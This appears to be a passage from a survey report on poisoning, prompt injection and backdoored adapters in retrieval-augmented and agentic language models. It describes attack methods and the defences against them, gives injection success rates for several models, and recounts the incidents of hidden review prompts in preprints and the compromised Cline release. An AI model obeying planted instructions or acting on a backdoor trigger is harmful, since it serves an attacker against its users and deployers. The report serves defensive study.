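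An attack on integrity can aim at one answer, as *PoisonedRAG* does, or at the general tone of answers about a topic, a company or a person. A broad attack does not require the attacker to know the exact questions in advance. It also fits the finding that closed models shift their stated opinions towards whichever arguments they receive. Of the 64 attack studies in the survey, 31 have a broad target, including attempts to copy as much of a private corpus as possible. Only two of the 56 defence studies address broad targets, and both protect private data. The survey therefore lists no dedicated defence against a campaign to slant many answers about one topic.

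The table sorts the same studies by where the attacker or the defence acts.

| Point of entry | Attack studies | Defence studies |
|---|---|---|
| The corpus, before retrieval | 42 | 4 |
| The search for passages | 5 | 12 |
| Retrieved text in the context | 1 | 21 |
| Extraction of private content | 16 | 19 |

In most of the studies in the first row, the attacker adds ordinary text documents. Others target the notes an AI agent keeps between sessions, databases of linked facts, images, or the code examples that a programming assistant consults. False entries in an agent's notes can last longest because they may influence tasks in later sessions. Xu and colleagues used a language model to screen the literature and chose the final studies themselves, so the counts are approximate, but the gap between 42 and 4 is too large to result from how they selected studies. Researchers mostly attack the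 corpus, then try to repair the damage after the false text has been retrieved.

### Provenance controls

Provenance is the record of where a passage came from and who has changed it. A deployer can use it to decide what may enter the corpus. The library could admit only pages that staff have approved and keep readers' book reviews in a separate collection, which the chatbot doesn't search when answering questions about rules.

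Two of the four corpus-level defences in the survey work this way. D-RAG spreads provenance records and access control over several parties, so that no single party can alter them. Proof-Carrying Answers uses cryptography to tie each answer to its evidence, so a reader can verify that nobody has swapped the evidence.

All such controls assume that approved authors are honest and that their accounts are secure. A signature proves who published a statement, but the statement can still be false. Xu and colleagues give no success rates for either system, and *ToxicRAG* (2026), another attack study, lists provenance defences among the things still to test. How much these controls reduce ordinary accuracy is also unmeasured, but it must depend on which sources the deployer excludes. A library loses little by ignoring book reviews when it answers questions about opening hours, but a product that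 answers questions about current events needs sources that nobody has vetted in advance.

### Filtering retrieved text

Filters remove suspicious passages after retrieval, before the model reads them. The simplest filters flag odd text, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability. Zou and colleagues found that any threshold strict enough to catch most planted passages also flagged a large share of the genuine ones. Language models write fluent text, so poor style no longer identifies planted passages. Removing exact duplicates had no effect either, because each planted passage had its own wording.

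Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, combine three checks, on the reasoning that a planted passage has trouble passing all of them at once:

1. A different encoder from the retriever's turns the passages into vectors again and groups them by similarity. The filter keeps the largest group.
2. A quick text comparison looks for surface traces that the known attack leaves behind.
3. A language model answers the question from its own knowledge and compares each passage with that answer. The filter drops a passage that strongly contradicts it without evidence of a genuine update.

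By default, the system runs the last check only when the first two disagree. The tests used GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 50 retrieved passages and five planted ones per question. The attack success rate fell from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and 64% to 4% on MS-MARCO. The filter took about 12 milliseconds per question.

The filter did not fully restore accuracy. Under attack, accuracy remained 2 percentage points below its no-attack level on Natural Questions, 6 points below on MS-MARCO and 16 points below on HotpotQA, where it fell from 74% to 58%. Questions that combine several facts are affected most, since losing one genuine passage can remove a fact the answer depends on.

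The results were also worse when attackers adapted their text to the filter. These attacks succeeded 32% of the time on Natural Questions. Running the language-model check on every question cut this to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds per question, which is too slow for most chatbots. Like other checks against the model's own knowledge, it can do little to catch false text about a company's internal rules and may remove a true correction.

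### Agreement across sources

A defence can go further than retrieving several independent sources and compare the retrieved passages with each other. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that does this and works with closed models, because it uses a separate open model to measure agreement between the passages.

The open model first processes the question alone, which gives an internal vector h₀. It then processes the question with each passage i, which gives hᵢ. The difference δᵢ = hᵢ − h₀ represents how that passage moves the model. All the passages share a subject, so the filter caps unusually large shifts and subtracts the average, leaving a vector zᵢ that reflects what is particular to each passage. It then looks for the centre of these vectors:

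c = arg min Σ ‖x − zᵢ‖

This point, the geometric median, has the smallest total distance to all the vectors. In one dimension it is the ordinary median. One extreme value cannot move the median far from the rest. For example, the numbers 1, 2, 2, 3 and 92 have an average of 20 but a median of 2. The filter scores each passage by its distance from c and from its nearest neighbours, and passes on at most half of them (rounded up).

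Quan and colleagues prove that the filter removes every planted passage under two main assumptions: that planted passages make up less than half of those retrieved, and that false claims produce vectors clearly different from those of true ones. They report low attack success and accuracy close to that of an undefended system. The first assumption is easier to check. If an attacker can get five passages into the results, the deployer has to retrieve at least 11. If the deployer retrieved only five, planted passages could be the majority, and the filter would then remove the true ones.

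Agreement among sources can mislead even without an attacker. If the library's corpus contains four old notices about renewals and one new one, the new notice is the outlier. Ten websites that copied the same article also count as ten sources. A deployer can reduce both problems without a new algorithm by deleting superseded documents and counting copies as one source.

### Certified bounds

Most defences are tested against particular attacks, and a new attack can make the results obsolete. A certified bound is a guarantee that covers every attack within a stated limit. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gave the first such bound for free-text answers from a retrieval system. Its method, RobustRAG, has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, so one false passage can corrupt only one of the separate answers.

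Multiple-choice questions show the principle. Suppose the system retrieves ten passages and the attacker controls one. The nine genuine passages produce nine votes. If the leading answer has v₁ votes and the runner-up v₂, the attacker cannot change the outcome as long as

v₁ − v₂ > k′

where k′ is the number of passages the attacker controls. A vote of 5 to 3, with one vote for another option, is safe because the lead is 2. A vote of 5 to 4 is not, since the attacker could force a tie. What the planted passage says makes no difference to this calculation.

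Free-text answers are harder to compare because "Everest" and "Mount Everest" are different strings. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from the separate answers, counts each keyword once per answer and drops those below a threshold. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages. To certify a question, the researchers work out which keywords an attacker could push over the threshold, generate an answer for every possible combination and record the worst result. This version needs only text from the model. A second version combines token probabilities at each step, so it can't be used with most current closed models.

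With one planted passage among ten, the system was guaranteed to answer 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions about recent news correctly. For questions with short free-text answers, the guarantee covered 31% to 38% of news questions and 26% to 36% of Natural Questions. With the open model Mistral-7B and the keyword method, accuracy on the free-text news questions without an attack was 71%, compared with 69% for ordinary retrieval, and the guarantee covered 38%. So for roughly a third of these questions, the system answered correctly without an attack but was not guaranteed to do so under one.

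The defence lowered scores more for longer answers. The open model Llama 2 scored 71.8 out of 100 on writing short biographies with ordinary retrieval and 62.2 with the keyword method, which loses the connections between facts. The system took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long per question. The guarantee weakens as the number of planted passages grows and disappears when they make up half of the total. It requires useful genuine passages to outnumber planted ones, which is stricter than requiring most passages to be genuine, because many retrieved passages don't help answer the question.

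*PRA-RAG* (2026) also offers a certified bound but combines the passages differently. It reports success rates as low as 1% for the *PoisonedRAG* attack, with little loss of accuracy when there is no attack.

### Five defences against the same attacks

Studies of defences usually differ in their test conditions, so their main results are hard to compare. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested five defences against the same attacks, each with one planted passage among five. Besides RobustRAG, they tested rewording the question before retrieval, a prompt that tells the model to be sceptical (InstructRAG), a filter that groups passages and checks them against the model's knowledge (TrustRAG), and having the model reconcile the passages with its own knowledge before answering (AstuteRAG). The table averages their success rates over the three question sets and the four attacks that rely on false claims.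 It excludes a fifth attack, which gives the model an instruction.

| Defence | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 mini | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 64.5% | 79.8% |
| Rewording the question | 63.2% | 59.3% | 73.4% |
| TrustRAG | 50.9% | 47.3% | 61.2% |
| InstructRAG | 20.0% | 22.1% | 75.7% |
| RobustRAG | 21.0% | 15.8% | 23.8% |
| AstuteRAG | 8.2% | 56.5% | 61.6% |

AstuteRAG was the best defence for GPT-5.2 but among the weakest for GPT-5 mini, a model from the same company. A deployer therefore cannot choose a defence from published results without repeating the test on their own model. RobustRAG gave the most consistent results, probably because it limits each passage's influence and does not rely on the model to judge what is true.

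The test conditions favour defences that draw on the model's own knowledge. The researchers kept only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack, and the question sets cover general knowledge that a frontier model has often learned. Attack success also does not measure the harm that scepticism can do, such as the accuracy that Gemini 2.5 Flash lost on sound passages when it compared them with its own knowledge.

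### Tracing an answer back to a passage

If a poisoned passage gets through, the deployer needs to find it. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes RAGForensics, a system that lets users report a wrong answer by pressing a feedback button. It then searches the corpus for the passages responsible so that the deployer can delete them.

This assumes that the user recognises the error. The tone of the answer may be little help. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) found that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 gave wrong answers more confidently as the share of misleading passages rose.

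Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, try to raise the alarm before the model answers. Their method, TRACE, measures how strongly each token xᵢ in a passage pushes the model towards giving an answer:

influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ₓᵢ log P(y | x₁, …, xₙ)‖

Here y is a fixed opening such as "Yes, the answer is:", and the gradient measures how much its probability would change if the token's vector changed slightly. If the same influential words turn up in several passages, the method tests them again and then raises an alarm. Those words often reveal the answer the attacker wanted. The researchers tested the method on small open models. Because it needs gradients, a closed model's provider could run it but a deployer could not.

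On a balanced setting, TRACE detected 88% of poisoned questions and raised a false alarm on 13% of clean ones. It looks for coordinated passages that support one answer, so it can mistake genuine sources that agree for an attack. The false alarm rate was 39% on 17 questions for which at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer. On a more sensitive setting, TRACE detected 95% to 100% of attacks and took less time than the researchers' own version of RAGForensics, which detected 85% to 99%.

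False alarms matter more than these percentages suggest, because poisoned questions are presumably rare. If one question in 1,000 is poisoned, the balanced setting would produce about 132 alarms per 1,000 questions, and each alarm would have roughly a 1 in 150 chance of being real. A system that blocked every flagged question would refuse 13% of ordinary requests to stop, on average, less than one attack per 1,000 questions. The method is more useful for choosing which passages a person should inspect. That person would still have to find out whether a passage is false, because tracing shows only which passage influenced the answer.

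### How realistic are the tests?

All the success rates above begin with the false passage already in the corpus. The risk to a real product also depends on how often an attacker gets that far:

risk = P(enters the corpus) × P(fetched) × P(adopted)

The experiments estimate the last two factors. The first depends on who can write to the corpus. It may be close to zero for a collection that three librarians maintain, but it is much higher for the open web. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that attackers could tamper with at least 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

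In other ways the tests make the attack easier than it would be in practice. The attacker usually knows the exact question, the answer is a name or a number, and the retriever supplies a handful of passages with no reranker. *ToxicRAG* acknowledges that it used 100 questions per set, samples of the full corpora and four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and leaves larger models and production systems to future work. The tests of defences are easy too, since according to Xu and colleagues few studies check whether a defence holds against an attacker who knows about it.

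Google's AI Overviews, which summarise search results, once suggested putting glue on pizza. This is the best-known failure on the open web, though it was probably not an attack. Xiang and colleagues attribute it to unreliable content on indexed web pages. The search engine fetched a bad page and the model repeated it, so both conditions can hold in a product used by the public.

The attack studies describe hypothetical attacks on company document stores but report no real incidents. Zou and colleagues mention an insider who adds false texts to a private database, and Zhurekbay and colleagues mention a single altered entry in an internal knowledge base. Both are plausible, because employees can often edit shared documents without review. Such attacks would also be hard to recognise afterwards, because a poisoned answer looks like an ordinary mistake, answers to other questions are unaffected,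 and the attacker may have changed the document back. If the deployer has not recorded the passages used for each answer, there may be no evidence left to examine.

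## Prompt injection: instructions hidden in supplied text

In prompt injection, a model receives text as material but follows it as an instruction. This differs from poisoning, which changes what the model treats as true. Suppose a reader's review in the library's corpus contains an instruction for any AI system to recommend a particular bookshop. If the chatbot's next answer about that book ends with an advertisement for the shop, the chatbot has followed a stranger's instruction.

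Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, distinguish direct from indirect prompt injection. In direct injection, the attacker types the instruction into the conversation. In indirect injection, the application brings the instruction into the context from a web page, e-mail, document or tool result. Greshake and colleagues gave the first account of the indirect form in 2023 and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. The indirect form matters most for knowledge modules because the deployer's own retriever delivers the text, so the attacker never has to contact the chatbot.

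Natanzi and Tang also separate injection from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to break its safety rules. An injected instruction may involve an action that no safety rule forbids. For example, forwarding an e-mail is a normal task for an assistant and does harm only if the wrong person asked for it.

### Where injection ends and poisoning begins

One way to tell a false fact from an injected instruction is to imagine that every factual claim in the text is true. If acting on the text would still be wrong, the problem is the instruction, because its author had no right to direct the model; otherwise, the problem is a false fact.

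Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices, and someone adds a document to the corpus that gives a false new account number for a supplier. The agent sends the money to that account. This is poisoning rather than prompt injection, because the document contains no instructions and the payment would have been correct if the account number had been. The company could still lose about as much money as it would from an injection, and a model that never followed instructions in documents would make the same payment.

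Advice is harder to classify because it is both information and instruction. A deployer who installs an advisor for tax returns wants the closed model to act on its suggestions, so acting on them isn't injection. The model would have no such permission to act on the same suggestion in a book review. Whether a text is an injection therefore depends on who wrote it and what the deployer or user asked the model to take from that author, not on its wording alone. Permission to act on the tax advisor's suggestions also extends only to the job the deployer gave it. If its output included an instruction to e-mail the return to an outside address, that instruction would be an injection even though the deployer chose the module.

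A false statement about authority can be both a poisoned fact and a prompt injection. Suppose a planted document contains the false claim that the library's management requires chatbots to collect readers' card numbers. This is a poisoned fact because complying would be right if the claim were true. But it also passes off a stranger's order as the deployer's, and most researchers would probably call it an injection. A model can reliably reject such a claim only if the deployer's genuine orders never arrive inside a document.

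### One stream of tokens

A language model has no separate entrance for orders. The standing instructions s, the user's question q and the retrieved documents d all reach it as a single sequence of tokens, from which it computes the probability of an answer y:

p(y | s, q, d)

Markers show where each part of the sequence begins, but they are tokens too. Training teaches the model to give more weight to an instruction in s than to one in d, but nothing in the arithmetic prevents a sentence in d from having the same effect as one in s.

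Older software had a similar flaw. Programs used to insert the text visitors typed into web forms directly into database commands, so a visitor could type in a command. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Researchers have not found an equivalent way to separate instructions from other text inside a language model.

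Training models to ignore every instruction in a document would not be a good solution, because users often want the model to follow such instructions. They ask an agent to apply a style guide or fix the fault described in a bug report. Skills also consist almost entirely of instructions in a file.

### How providers rank the sources of instructions

Providers instead tell their models whose instructions take precedence. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company intends its models to behave. At its core is a "chain of command". As OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains, each policy and each instruction has an authority level, which the model uses to decide what applies when instructions conflict. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, gives the order in an earlier version:

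1. Platform, meaning OpenAI's own rules
2. Developer, the deployer in the terms used here
3. User
4. Guideline, meaning defaults that deployers and users can change
5. Untrusted text

The last level covers quoted passages, attached files and tool results. By default, an instruction in such text counts only as information about the text. A deployer or user can give it authority, for example by telling the model to follow the steps in an attached file.

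OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, lists five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, and treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest sign of what people want. On that approach, a model shouldn't follow a hidden order in a web page, both because the order has low rank and because it isn't evidence of what the user wants.

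Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why, leads to a similar result. In the version published in January 2026, Claude should take instructions only from Anthropic, the "operators" who build products, and users, and treat documents, search results and tool outputs as information. If a user shares an e-mail that contains instructions, Claude should take their presence into account but act on what the user and the operator want. Claude should also judge how far to believe such material. It can normally rely on a well-established programming tool but should be more doubtful about a poor website. A source can therefore be fully credible without having any authority to instruct Claude.

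### The rank of a user's own module

Neither document has a special rank for knowledge modules. Under OpenAI's order, the rank of a module's text depends on where it enters the context, whoever chose the module:

| Where the text enters | Default rank | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer's standing instructions | Developer | An order hidden in a retrieved passage can pass for the deployer's |
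| The user's message, as ordinary text | User | The model follows advice, unless the deployer's instructions conflict with it |
| A quotation, attached file or tool result | None | The model can use facts but need not follow advice |

Pasting search results into the standing instructions is an easy way to build a retrieval system, but it therefore gives every author in the corpus the same authority as the deployer. A user cannot give a source that authority. If the deployer has told the chatbot to answer only from the company's documents, the chatbot will follow that instruction even when a user supplies a better source.

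The middle row is less clear-cut than it looks, because a model has to infer which parts of a user's message are the user's own words. Anthropic's latest Opus model, Claude Opus 5.5, is an example of how this can go wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, reports that the model performed about as well as Claude Opus 5 or better on every injection test, but warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Digital Matters' blog post *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) says the weakness is in how the model handles text that staff paste into a message. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, lists the same problem and recommends marking pasted text.

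This weakness helps a user who runs a small advisor on their own computer and pastes its output into the chat, because the model will tend to do what the advisor recommends. It also makes it dangerous to paste in an e-mail from a stranger. Marking the text protects the user against the e-mail, but advice marked in the same way would lose its influence on the model, so the user would have to state which of the two the model should follow.

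### Corrections under a ranking rule

In principle, a rule that gives retrieved text no authority to instruct the model should not weaken a correction. Knowledge Card's election card supplied the name of a winner, which the closed model only has to accept as evidence. Advisors and skills, however, work by having the model follow their instructions, so someone with authority needs to vouch for them.

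In practice, credibility and authority may be hard to separate, because genuine corrections often come as commands. A new library notice may require staff to stop applying the old renewal rule, and medical guidelines contain many directions. A safeguard that flags anything resembling an order could remove both. Training a model to treat documents cautiously could also make it give less weight to the facts in them. The experiments on knowledge conflicts make this plausible, since Gemini 2.5 Flash lost accuracy on sound passages when it had to check them against its own knowledge. However, Gemini was instructed to doubt the facts, whereas a ranking rule only requires a model to disregard the orders.

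Safeguards against prompt injection can also make a model reject true corrections. To measure this, a deployer could place the same correction in the standing instructions, the user's message and a tool result, and count how often the model adopts it from each. Anthropic's injection results for Claude Fable 5.1 include how often attacks got through, but not how often the safeguards stopped genuine documents. Until providers publish that second figure, deployers cannot tell how many true corrections are lost in achieving a low injection rate.

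### Two incidents

In July 2025, the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that it had found hidden instructions for AI systems to give a favourable review in 17 research preprints, with lead authors from 14 institutions in eight countries. The instructions were invisible to a human reader and would work only if a reviewer gave the paper to a chatbot, which many conferences forbid. Nobody has shown how many reviews they changed, but one author withdrew a paper from a conference after the report. This was indirect injection through pasted or uploaded documents, in which the reviewer who supplied the document was also the person deceived.

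The second case did more direct damage. In February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of the coding assistant Cline that installed another AI agent on users' computers without their consent. People downloaded it about 4,000 times in roughly eight hours. Shortly before, the security researcher Adnan Khan had disclosed a weakness in the AI agent that Cline's makers used to sort incoming bug reports. Anyone could file a report, and the agent could run commands on a system connected with the one that published new versions. Khan attributes the theft of the publishing credentials to this weakness. The agent had to read strangers' text to sort the reports, but it could have done so without any route to those credentials.

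Checking untrusted material with an AI agent carries the same risk. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, describes an exploit in which third-party material takes control of the agent assessing its security. The exploit is a demonstration with no known victims, but it matters for deployers planning to use an agent to screen a corpus for poisoned passages.

### Injection rates in autumn 2026

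An injection rate means little without the number of attempts the attacker had and the tools the model could use. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives an example from late 2025. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, one strong attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, ten attempts in 33.6% and 100 attempts in 63%. If every attempt had the same independent chance p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

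1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

which gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The measured figures grow more slowly, which suggests that the model resisted some attacks consistently and fell for others almost every time. A single attempt therefore says little about a patient attacker, and the formula overstates what patience achieves.

The tools a model uses matter as much. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 prompt injection attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time.

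The most detailed recent figures come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026. It includes a benchmark that Gray Swan built with the British and American government AI institutes and several developers. Gray Swan took 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models in public competitions and ran them in 37 scenarios where the attacker aimed to cause serious harm, such as stealing private data or moving money. The attacker found a working attack against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, the rate was 4.8% for Claude Opus 5, 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others.

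Gray Swan ran this test, but Anthropic published the comparison. The Claude models ran without their special protection against injection, while the other companies' models may have had some. That would tend to favour the competitors, so Claude's lead is probably real.

Even a 0.1% success rate matters when an attack is easy to repeat. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same e-mail to a thousand inboxes. If the benchmark rate carried over to real products, an e-mail that reached 10,000 agents would succeed against about ten.

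Known attacks also go out of date. In July, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, Gray Swan's test found an attack success rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5 after 15 attempts. In the September version, which had 670 new attacks and nine new scenarios, the rates were 4.8% and 6.5%. Part of the test procedure also changed, but Anthropic found that this had little effect on the rates, so the newer attacks are the more likely cause of the increase.

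Anthropic therefore also uses attackers that adapt. Gray Swan's program Shade learns which attacks work through repeated trials on the same scenarios used in the test. The browser test instead uses attacks that had already succeeded against the older Claude Opus 4.7. Each cell in the table shows the share of attempts against Fable 5.1 that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios with at least one success.

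| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Without injection safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier Shade | 200 | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 2.05% (18 of 40) |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 200 | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |
| Operating a computer by its screen | 200 | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.07% (2 of 14) |
| Web browser | 10 | 2.64% (10 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) |

The same model can thus look nearly immune or badly exposed. Anthropic is right to call the stronger coding test highly permissive, because a real attacker usually cannot rehearse on the target's own system, and 200 attempts might attract attention. The table gives rough upper and lower limits for the risk, and most products will fall between them.

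Anthropic uses a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to detect requests that could help with cyberattacks, and it passes those requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger coding test, about 64% of the requests meant for Fable 5.1 went to the older model. Every successful attack was among them, and none was among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 handled itself. This does not prove that Fable 5.1 is immune, since the classifier may have diverted the most dangerous attacks. For deployers, this means that a safeguard against one kind of misuse can lower protection against another, and that the model named in the contract may not be the one that reads the documents.

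Smaller models are improving too. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports progress for Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October. Model size is a poor guide to resistance. Claude Sonnet 5 had a rate of 0.28% in the browser test without safeguards, lower than Fable 5.1's.

Gray Swan's benchmark covers only attempts at irreversible harm. An injection that asks a chatbot to praise a product or leave out a competitor looks much less suspicious, and it would suit someone who wants to influence a knowledge module. The benchmark's rates for theft and deletion may not apply to such injections.

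### Training and marking

The most basic defence is to train the model to respect the ranking. Developers generate conversations in which a low-ranked instruction contradicts a high-ranked one, and reward the model for acting as if the low-ranked instruction were absent. This training probably explains much of the progress since 2025, but it can work better for some sources than others. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, does better on web pages and tools but is weak on pasted text.

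Deployers cannot train a closed model, but they can mark untrusted text. They put retrieved passages between clear labels, or alter them in a regular way, and explain in the standing instructions that the model should treat marked text only as material, not as instructions. Hines and colleagues at Microsoft, who named this "spotlighting" in 2024, reported that it cut attack success on GPT models from over 50% to under 2%. Marking takes little effort and is worth doing, but it still relies on the model to respond correctly to the marks, which are tokens in the same stream as the untrusted text.

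Results like these rarely hold when the attacker knows the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, including spotlighting, against attacks adapted to each. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations had mostly reported success rates near zero. In August 2025, Willison (2025) quoted the security expert Bruce Schneier: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." That December, according to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded that the problem may never be fully solved. Attack success rates in 2026 are much lower, but no provider guarantees that its model will follow the ranking.

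Anthropic adds a further layer of defence with separate detectors called "probes", which inspect each tool result before the model acts on it and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. In the stronger coding test, the probes reduced the number of successful attacks on Fable 5.1 by more than three-quarters, but at least one attack still succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios. The probes made no difference in the screen test.

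### Separating planning from reading

A more thorough approach keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich did this in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), with a system called CaMeL. Suppose a user asks an agent to send the minutes of a meeting to the person named in them:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that finds the minutes, extracts the name, looks up the address and sends the file.
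2. A second model reads the minutes. It has no tools, and it can only return the piece of information the program asked for.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It records where each value came from and checks every action against fixed rules, for example that private files may go only to colleagues.

An instruction in the minutes cannot add a step, because the planner never reads it. This protection does not depend on either model's judgement. With its guarantees in force, CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for a system without the defence.

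This design is less flexible because the planner must set the steps in advance. It suits fixed routines better than open-ended research, where each document determines what to look for next. It also doesn't protect against false facts. If the minutes contain the wrong name, the program will look up the wrong colleague and send them the file.

Some knowledge modules fit this design better than others. Retrieved documents and knowledge cards can stay on the reading side. A skill has to reach the planner because its purpose is to change the plan, so the deployer has to trust the skill's author. An advisor is safe on the planning side only if it sees nothing but the user's request. The coding advisor of Asawa and colleagues comments on the agent's recent actions, which may include text from files. If the advisor repeated an instruction from one of those files, the planner would receive it as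 advice from a trusted module, with no indication that it came from a file.

### Permissions and confirmation

Deployers can also limit what a successful injection can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends established security controls that do not depend on a model's behaviour, such as running agents in a closed-off environment, giving them only the access their task needs, and keeping logs for later investigation. Natanzi and Tang write that the same string of text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

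Anthropic describes any agent as exposed if it can both read private data and act on the user's behalf. The library can keep those abilities apart. The chatbot that reads book reviews doesn't need access to loan records, and the one that renews loans doesn't need to read reviews. An instruction injected into a review could then spoil an answer but could not affect a reader's account. Such limits work equally well against poisoned facts, because they restrict the agent regardless of what caused its error. But they also remove the convenience people use agents for, and an assistant that manages someone's inbox has to read strangers' emails.

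The agent can ask the user before taking actions that remain risky. This works if requests are rare and easy to judge, but people get used to them. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of its permission requests. Some of that is surely because most requests were fine, but a person who nearly always approves will probably miss a dangerous one. Claude Code now uses auto mode by default, in which a classifier blocks actions it flags as dangerous. Auto mode and the probes together stopped every attack on Fable 5.1 in the browser test. The probes check incoming text and the classifier checks outgoing actions, so an attack has to get past both.

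Neither a classifier nor a user can judge an action without the relevant facts. When the invoice agent asks for approval, the supplier's name and the amount are both correct, and few people remember an account number well enough to notice that it has changed. The user could check the number if the request also included the document it came from and the fact that the last payment went to a different account.

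## Malicious models, adapters and skills from public hubs

In retrieval poisoning and indirect injection, an attacker plants text that somebody else's module delivers, but an attacker can also publish the module itself. In *Knowledge Card*, Feng and colleagues warned that someone could pass off a card trained on propaganda as harmless. In the paper's ethics statement, they proposed that researchers adapt existing defences against manipulated language models and that hubs enforce their rules on sharing models, but they tested neither remedy.

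Their design also relies on the contributor's honesty. Each contributor submits a short description of the card, which the system uses to choose cards in top-down integration. If the library from the earlier examples installs a card labelled "local history", the closed model can judge the card only by that label. The factuality selector would remove some false statements, but propaganda often consists of true statements chosen to favour one side, and Wikipedia may support all of them.

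Feng and colleagues suggest that factuality scores could also help people judge cards contributed by strangers. The scores might expose a card that is wrong about most things, but a card built to give false information about one subject would be hard to spot. If its statements normally score 0.8 but its false statements, given on 1% of questions, score 0.2, its average falls only to 0.794.

### Why weights are harder to inspect than documents

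A librarian who doubts a document can read it and compare it with an earlier version. A card based on OPT-1.3B is a file of 1.3 billion numerical weights. Reading them would not show what the card will generate about the town's mayor, because each statement depends on many weights, which also contribute to many other statements. In practice, the librarian has to query the card and read its answers.

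A backdoor is hard to find this way because the hidden behaviour appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The formula for repeated injection attempts also gives the chance that a test includes the trigger. If one question in 10,000 contains it, a test of 600 questions has a 6% chance of including it, and a test needs about 30,000 questions for a 95% chance. If the trigger is a phrase that nobody would type by accident, ordinary testing will almost never find it.

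Adapters are smaller files that carry the same risk, and a deployer may use one in the small open model that writes a module's text. *Modular Pluralism* trained its own adapters for its community models, but many deployers download adapters from strangers.

### What the adapter studies found

Dong, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *The Philosopher's Stone*, were the first to study backdoored adapters for large language models systematically. They used the open models LLaMA, with up to 33 billion parameters, and ChatGLM2. They assumed an attacker who has only a consumer graphics card and publishes the adapter on a hub. In one experiment, a medical adapter for ChatGLM2 recommended the attacker's chosen drug for more than 92.5% of questions containing the trigger. In another, an adapter made an AI agent download a harmless stand-in for malware in up to 86% of attempts.

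Without the trigger, the adapters behaved normally. The attacker's words appeared in less than 1% of answers to ordinary questions. People who compared answers from clean and backdoored models could barely tell them apart and rated the backdoored ones slightly higher. A good score on a public leaderboard is therefore no evidence that an adapter is safe, and attackers may use one to attract downloads.

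Dong and colleagues then tried three defences:

- **Inspecting the weights.** The backdoored adapters had similar statistics and stood apart from most adapters on the hub. But clean adapters trained with the same settings had those statistics too, so the test had picked up the training settings.
- **Scanning with prompts.** The researchers had four language models write 600 test questions, assuming that the defender knew what kind of request to try but not the trigger. In the most successful case, 22 questions set off the backdoor. In the others, at most six did, which is close to the rate on ordinary questions.
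- **Retraining on clean data.** The backdoors still worked after twice the usual amount of training.

Scanning was the most promising of the three. The 22 successful questions resembled the trigger in meaning, so a program that kept refining its best guesses might recover the trigger.

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, developed this kind of test further. The adapter was itself a security tool, which sorted prompts into injection attempts and harmless requests. A deployer might download such a filter to protect a retrieval system. After training on data with a small share of altered examples, the adapter remained about 95% accurate on ordinary prompts but classified every attack containing the trigger as harmless.

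Lelle's behavioural test adds a range of phrases to known attacks and records how often the adapter changes its verdict. A high average rate across all phrases indicates a broad backdoor, and a single phrase that stands out indicates a narrow one. The probability that a poisoned adapter looked more suspicious than a clean one was 1.00 when some of the test phrases resembled the trigger and about 0.92 when none did (0.5 is no better than guessing). Even when none did, the test caught 83% to 87% of the poisoned adapters without a false alarm. With a different kind of trigger, however, the search for a phrase that stands out failed completely.

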